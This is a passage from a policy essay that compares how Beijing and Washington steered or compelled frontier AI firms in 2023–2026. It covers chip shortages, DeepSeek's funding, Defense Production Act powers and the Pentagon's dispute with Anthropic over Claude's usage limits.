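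Most of this gap comes from American export controls. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its best chip is about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines needed to print the densest chips. Memory is just as serious a problem. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Beijing could not remove these limits quickly by giving instructions to AI labs.

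State direction caused a different part of the shortage, the American chips that China could have bought but didn't. One of these, the H200, computes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On Somala and Bye's figures, that would be about four times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

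The figure of three million chips is hypothetical and comes from an argument for keeping the controls. Nvidia might never have been allowed to sell that many, but even 300,000 would have provided almost four times Horinger's capacity. If Beijing has turned down purchases on anything like that scale, its policy has deprived Chinese labs of a great deal of compute during the race.

Beijing had a reason to accept slower progress at its labs. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and did not agree to allow them again until July. A country that depends on American chips could lose its supply just when a crisis begins. If Chinese labs bought Nvidia's products freely, Huawei would also have fewer customers and get less help with its software from engineers at firms like DeepSeek. Restricting Nvidia purchases therefore slows Chinese labs in a race now but could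 help the state in a later emergency. Whether this is worthwhile depends on when the emergency comes, which Beijing cannot know.

The two causes also interact, because without American controls, Beijing would have had less need to create a domestic alternative quickly. But they affected DeepSeek at different times. DeepSeek already owned working Nvidia chips when it tried to train on Huawei chips in 2025, so official encouragement probably explains the resulting delay better than scarcity does. Limits on Chinese chip production better explain the slow delivery of its Huawei order in 2026.

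### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek started as a hedge fund's side project and took no outside money until 2026. Lin wrote in early June that it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund. He saw this as DeepSeek being pulled toward the state.

Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, including around 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The National AI Fund did not lead the round and invested only 1 billion yuan, according to 陈 (2026) in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. At the 400 billion yuan valuation that Jiang gives, that would buy about a quarter of 1 percent of the company.

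The state gained more from the terms of its investment than from the amount. The other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, got no vote in DeepSeek, and agreed not to sell for five years. The National AI Fund invested directly, got voting rights, and was free to sell. Its vote is far too small to overrule Liang but may give officials better information about what the company is doing.

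State-owned companies played a larger part in the second round, which raised nearly $16 billion in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Registration records from November show that the investors joined through a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the stake of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, at about 7.7 percent of the partnership, which would give it about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each contributed more than China Mobile. China Telecom, also state-owned, took part too.

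Investor demand was so strong that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target, so it did not need the state's money. But it may have wanted the computing infrastructure that some state-backed investors could offer. According to Lin, the company preferred those investors because compute was scarce. This is mobilization by consent, in which Beijing gains influence over a firm by supplying something it lacks. That influence may last only as long as the shortage does.

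### Price wars and rival provinces

Beijing has been less successful at controlling competition between AI firms. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Chinese commentators call such ruinous competition involution, or *neijuan*. Firms also hire away each other's researchers, which is easy because nearly all the leading labs are within a two-hour flight of one another.

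In 2025 the government began a campaign against "involution", asking industries from electric cars to AI to compete on quality instead of price. DeepSeek still permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent in 2026. The government had halted Ant's listing in ten days, but a price war is harder to stop because it involves the incentives of thousands of companies rather than a single action by one. Lin counts 5,100 AI firms in China.

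Provincial governments make it even harder for China to unite behind a single AI project. Lin reports that more than 30 of them are backing their own AI champions, sometimes companies based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as a reason to invest and does not mention national security. When officials compete for promotion, a party-state can have as much trouble agreeing on one project as a market does.

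This rivalry has also scattered compute. Local governments rushed to build data centers, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that some were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Beijing was planning a national network to sell the spare computing power. In an emergency, the idle chips could run copies of a finished model, but thousands of chips of different makes in distant provinces can't easily train one large model together.

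The waste would be useful in a crisis because Bolton and Farrell's uninformed planner would lose little by picking the wrong lab when several Chinese labs have built models of similar quality. Lin warns of longer-term harm, because firms fighting to survive focus on efficiency and quick deployment and do too little basic research, which might decide an AI race.

### What the military buys

Analysts disagree about how much China's AI firms work for its armed forces. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. Others point to "military-civil fusion", an official policy of using civilian technology for defense, and assume that private companies have to take part.

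*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. About 1,560 organizations had won at least one contract. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were among the biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations with two or more contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Most of those companies were founded after 2010.

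The CSET data show that many private technology companies sell to China's military, so defense procurement is not closed to them. However, most of these firms are small suppliers of drones, sensors, software and similar products, and the data do not show frontier labs building models to order. The data also cover only public procurement notices, where the most sensitive contracts are the least likely to appear.

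Open models make the distinction even harder to draw. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organizations. The official accused the company of willingly helping the military. The records alone can't establish that, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and a contractor can install one on an army server without asking the company. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had earlier adapted a Meta model without Meta's agreement.

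A state can use a downloaded model without securing the developer's compliance. This makes deployment quicker for China, but also for any other government willing to use the same model. The advantage is limited to models that a lab has already released. The state still needs the firm if it wants a new model for a military purpose or wants the lab's engineers to fix one.

### Why Beijing has not taken over a lab

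China could probably seize a frontier lab more easily than the United States could. The Cairo Review argues that China prefers to steer labs rather than seize them because a nationalized lab could lose its best people. The labs also depend on contact with researchers abroad and on paying customers. In policy documents, China promises researchers better pay and more freedom to change jobs, which suggests that officials worry about losing them.

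Another explanation for the absence of seizures is that Beijing has not needed them. It can withhold a registration, direct state-owned firms to buy from one lab and not another, or offer scarce compute to a company that cooperates. If these measures usually work, the absence of seizures doesn't show that officials fear losing talent. Both arguments appear in the essay, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

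Officials have also tried to keep AI talent in China by restricting travel. Early in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such measures can stop engineers from emigrating, but those engineers can still leave for less demanding jobs in China.

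According to the essay, Beijing would probably consider harsher measures if a lab became indispensable but resisted official guidance, if war threatened over Taiwan, or if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on firms with other priorities. Even then, tighter licensing, state control over compute and direct instructions would probably come before any change of ownership. This order would also be practical in an emergency of a few weeks, because officials who took over a lab would still need its engineers to run it.

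## How the United States has drawn on its AI firms, 2023 to 2026

The US government has not taken over a frontier lab either. It has mostly bought what AI firms already sell. Its strongest legal power over them is the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026 but never used.

### What the Defense Production Act can do

The Defense Production Act gives the president three powers that matter to an AI firm. A priority order requires a firm to serve the government before other customers. If a team repairing water utilities and a bank both needed the same model at a busy hour, the developer would have to serve the team first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the act's workhorse and notes that agencies use it regularly, including for software. A lab could probably pass the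 priority on to its cloud provider, as ventilator makers did with their suppliers, which would help because labs often rent their chips.

The allocation power goes further, letting the president make a capable firm accept a contract and decide who gets scarce materials, services and facilities. The White House would need it to carry out the plan in *AI 2027* to move data centers from trailing companies to the leading one. Officials used it in the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminum but have barely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies in the pandemic.

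Before using these powers to control a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips would probably qualify. A finished model is harder to call scarce because the company can copy it, though running the copies still requires chips.

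The third power is to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to order developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, safety tests and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. About three months later the White House said it had begun compelling these reports. That was slow, given that the companies only had to describe work they were already doing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

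Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the stopgap spending law extended it to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress passed that law by large majorities and Trump signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act is therefore still in force as of December 5.

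A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 but let the president use its priority power only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. This condition might not slow a president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

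In June 2026, Trump invoked the act to increase weapon supplies after a conflict with Iran had run down American stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). There is no public sign that any president has used the act to direct a frontier lab's work.

### New terms and new models

Lawyers disagree about whether the act could force an AI firm to change what it sells. Rozenshtein distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon could have made of Anthropic. It could have asked for the same model without the limits in Anthropic's contract, or ordered the company to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks.

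In the first case, the government would argue that it wants an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would reply that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without those limits, so the government is asking for a new product. The difference matters because federal rules normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power favors the government in this argument.

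A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But a court might hesitate, as one did when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. The FBI relied on a weaker law in that case, though. Forced retraining could also raise a free-speech problem if judges see a company's training choices as expression.

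What the government demands under the Defense Production Act affects how quickly it can get it, as well as whether the demand is legal. Refusing an order can be a crime, so a firm would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Giving the government priority or deleting a contract clause takes almost no engineering, so the military could get what it wanted before a judge ruled. Retraining a model would take longer and depend on researchers who might object to the work, which would give a judge more time to stop it. The act is therefore likely to work fastest when the government wants something a lab already makes.

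### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Anthropic's contract ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon had accepted those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

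| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs a formal determination |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders its offices to remove Claude within 180 days |
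| March 26 | A judge in California temporarily blocks a parallel designation under a different law |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to pause the March 3 designation |
| May | Eight companies agree to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks |
| August 27 | The California judge strikes down the parallel designation |
| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the March 3 designation, 2–1 |
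| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

*Several dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the September opinion, and from the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed.*

On February 24, Hegseth had threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would push its products out of defense work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model. Rozenshtein notes that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is indispensable. A defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

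Hegseth made the Pentagon's main argument when he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would not let a company dictate the terms of military operations or object to individual uses. He cited a claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied the claim. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that commanders face too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. This is a serious argument, because an army that plans around a model has to know it will work when needed.

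Amodei replied that the two limits had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do in surveillance. Anthropic offered to adapt its other usage rules. It later told the courts that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

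The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin called the parallel designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

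The appeals court majority in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military functions that the contract allowed. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant to cover suppliers that might sabotage a product, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

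The dispute was still going on in late November, with no public settlement. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had said in early September that the supply-chain label still stood (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

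### Changing suppliers instead of compelling one

Trump's order gave the military up to six months to switch from Claude to other models. American strikes on Iran began the day after the order, and commanders reportedly used Claude in them. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic's models. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, about four weeks after the 180-day limit. By comparison, the department wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

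The Pentagon probably lost time in the short run. It spent seven months, some of them during a war, replacing Anthropic's Claude, which already worked. There is no public evidence that the company's limits on its use had blocked a mission. One source told Axios that Claude was ahead of its rivals in several military applications, including offensive hacking, so the replacements may also have been worse at first.

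In return, the Pentagon got the terms it wanted and stopped depending on one company. Part of that change would have happened anyway, because xAI had already signed a contract to bring its Grok model into classified settings and the Pentagon was in talks with OpenAI and Google. OpenAI announced a classified agreement on the night of February 27. It accepted all lawful uses, though it said the deal still protected limits similar to Anthropic's. Having alternatives may justify seven months of disruption if a supplier is likely to refuse something important in a future emergency.

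The government almost never had to compel a company because it could choose among suppliers. Hegseth never had to find out whether the DPA covered his demand, because other companies accepted his terms. Governments that wanted changes to iPhones during the pandemic couldn't turn to another supplier, because only Apple could make those changes. If three labs have good enough models and each independently has a one-in-four chance of refusing a request, the chance that all three refuse is less than 2 percent, compared with 25 percent if there is only one lab.

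If one lab refused the government, others would tend to refuse too, because the labs hire from the same small group of researchers. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. If the two companies had heeded it, the Pentagon would have had to back down or test its legal powers.

Independent courts did little to slow the switch. In April the Washington court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a conflict, MeriTalk reported, and sided with the military. It expedited the case and heard arguments on May 19, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It still ruled only after the Pentagon had moved most of the work. Judges might have intervened much sooner if the government had tried to force Anthropic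 to retrain Claude.

Eight companies signed up for classified work two months after the designation, even though punishing one supplier might have scared off others. The government then tightened its terms. Constantin notes that a presidential memo from June requires suppliers to get the government's permission before they switch off, weaken or alter a model that troops rely on. This should make AI more dependable for the military once a firm has agreed to supply it, but it also gives cautious firms another reason to refuse.

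### Mythos, early access and Fable 5

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that collects foreign intelligence, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model while the department was removing Claude. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April 2026 and at first limited access to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

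If the reports are right, the Pentagon could replace Claude for most purposes but still wanted Anthropic's best model for foreign-intelligence hacking. It also got the model without an order, even though Anthropic was suing the department at the time. This use did not obviously conflict with either of Anthropic's limits, so the company had little reason to refuse. There is no public record of how many days passed between the agency's request and its first use of the model.

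In June 2026 Trump also signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government new frontier models 30 days before release. This could save time at the first stage of mobilization, because officials could test a model themselves instead of relying on a company's description. An office that received a model 30 days early and met the Pentagon's target of deploying it within 30 days of release would have up to 60 days to prepare.

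The arrangement depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. A developer that is ahead of its rivals may not want to share a model early, and one in a dispute with the government may decline. China's registration system is compulsory but slower. Baidu waited five and a half months to open Ernie Bot to the public, while an American developer can give the government a model during its own final tests and lose little or no time.

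The government was much more forceful that same month, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, including Fable 5. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight. In February, Anthropic had refused to change its contract, but it carried out this order almost immediately.

| What the government wanted | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs, 2023 | The White House said it had begun compelling them | About three months |
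| All lawful uses of Claude, 2026 | Anthropic refused | Two days |
| Removal of Claude from classified work, 2026 | About 90 percent complete | About six months |
| Suspension of Fable 5, 2026 | Developers lost access | Overnight |

The suspension of Fable 5 was as quick as China's removal of Didi from app stores, and neither required anyone to build anything. Party-states therefore have no particular advantage in stopping a model quickly, at least when a company runs it on its own servers. Neither government could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

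Such orders may later reduce American labs' revenue from abroad. Foreign customers who lose a model overnight have reason to find a supplier that the US government can't cut off, and the suspension started a debate in India about building domestic AI. The labs use that revenue to help pay for compute, so repeated suspensions could weaken the companies the government would want to call on in a race.

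### What private money builds

The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. Most of it was for data centers and their chips, though the total also includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act, which is more than twice what Congress had provided for the act since 2020 and equal to about 17 days of the companies' planned 2026 spending.

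In 2026, US AI companies were competing to build computing capacity without any government order. In 1941, by contrast, the US government had to pay for new plants because carmakers did not want to risk their own money. The AI companies' spending is not mobilization, since they choose what to do with the compute. But it creates a large stock of chips that a government could redirect in a crisis, paying only for the use it needed.

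Private firms can also build very fast. In 2024 xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at its first large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Ford took 17 months to get from breaking ground at Willow Run to its first bomber. But xAI had less to build, because it used an empty appliance factory and bought finished chips, while Ford had to build both the plant and the tools.

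The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran many of them without air permits. Residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. The county health department approved permits for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site opened.

Most companies have to wait for power. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power plant that opened in 2023 did so nearly five years after its developer applied to connect it to the grid. Some data centers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, but buyers of large gas turbines also face long waits.

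Local opposition is the other main obstacle. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of American data center projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That figure uses the full announced value of each project, so a short delay counts for as much as a cancellation. Still, local governments can stop a project outright. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data center after residents protested its water and electricity use.

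Washington can speed up some data center and power projects by offering federal land and shortening its own reviews. In April 2026, Trump also used the Defense Production Act's financing powers to support natural gas supply and other energy projects. But the federal government has much less control over city councils and state utility regulators. Chinese local governments, by contrast, rushed to build data centers, and some ended up with more than they could use. Horinger has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, while American companies can buy the chips but struggle to get enough power to run them. These limits would hardly matter in a 60-day emergency, when the government would use existing data centers, but they could cause years of delay in a race.

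### How far state authority may grow

Some analysts use the term "soft nationalization" for growing state control over companies that stay in private hands. The state gains that control through access, contracts, conditions and shares. The June memo on military AI fits this description, and so does the government's early access to new models, although that access is voluntary.

Public stakes in frontier AI companies have been discussed, but the US government has not taken any. It did recently take shares in Intel in exchange for chip subsidies, though, and the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would set conditions on investments under that act. A small stake might give officials better information about a lab, as China's National AI Fund may get from DeepSeek, without letting them direct the lab's work. It would also give the government a financial interest in a company whose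 models it might need to suspend.

Some of the pressure for more state power comes from the companies themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

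Evaluators inside the labs would also help with mobilization, because they would know which lab was best placed for a job. In Bolton and Farrell's model, command loses value mainly because the planner lacks that knowledge. The waiting period would slow American labs in a race unless China accepted something similar, though a small delay may not matter much. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

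Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

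None of these was law in early December 2026. They deal mainly with testing and stopping models, and the government can already stop a model quickly. To make an unwilling lab build something, the government would still have to rely on the DPA and on the untested argument that the act covers new products.

### The Pentagon's switch and China's chip transition

The Pentagon's move away from Claude and DeepSeek's move toward Huawei chips were both attempts to replace a supplier that the state did not trust. At the deciding stage, Hegseth set a single rule in January 2026, while Beijing first encouraged the use of Huawei chips in early 2025 and gave firmer instructions that September. At the compliance stage, Anthropic openly refused within two days, and the Pentagon had recruited eight other companies by May. DeepSeek cooperated but kept Nvidia chips for training, and other Chinese firms smuggled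 in restricted ones. At the conversion stage, the Pentagon took about six months to switch most of its classified work. DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips failed, and it took until 2026 to adapt a major model to run on them. At the delivery stage, the Pentagon was about 90 percent finished some eight months after Hegseth's rule. DeepSeek was serving substantial traffic on Huawei chips about 22 months after Beijing first encouraged their use, but there was no public sign that it had moved its training. Much of this gap arose because the Pentagon exchanged one finished product for another, while DeepSeek had to rebuild its software for weaker chips that were in short supply. The American government was quicker mainly because it had good substitutes, and it might have done no better than Beijing without them.
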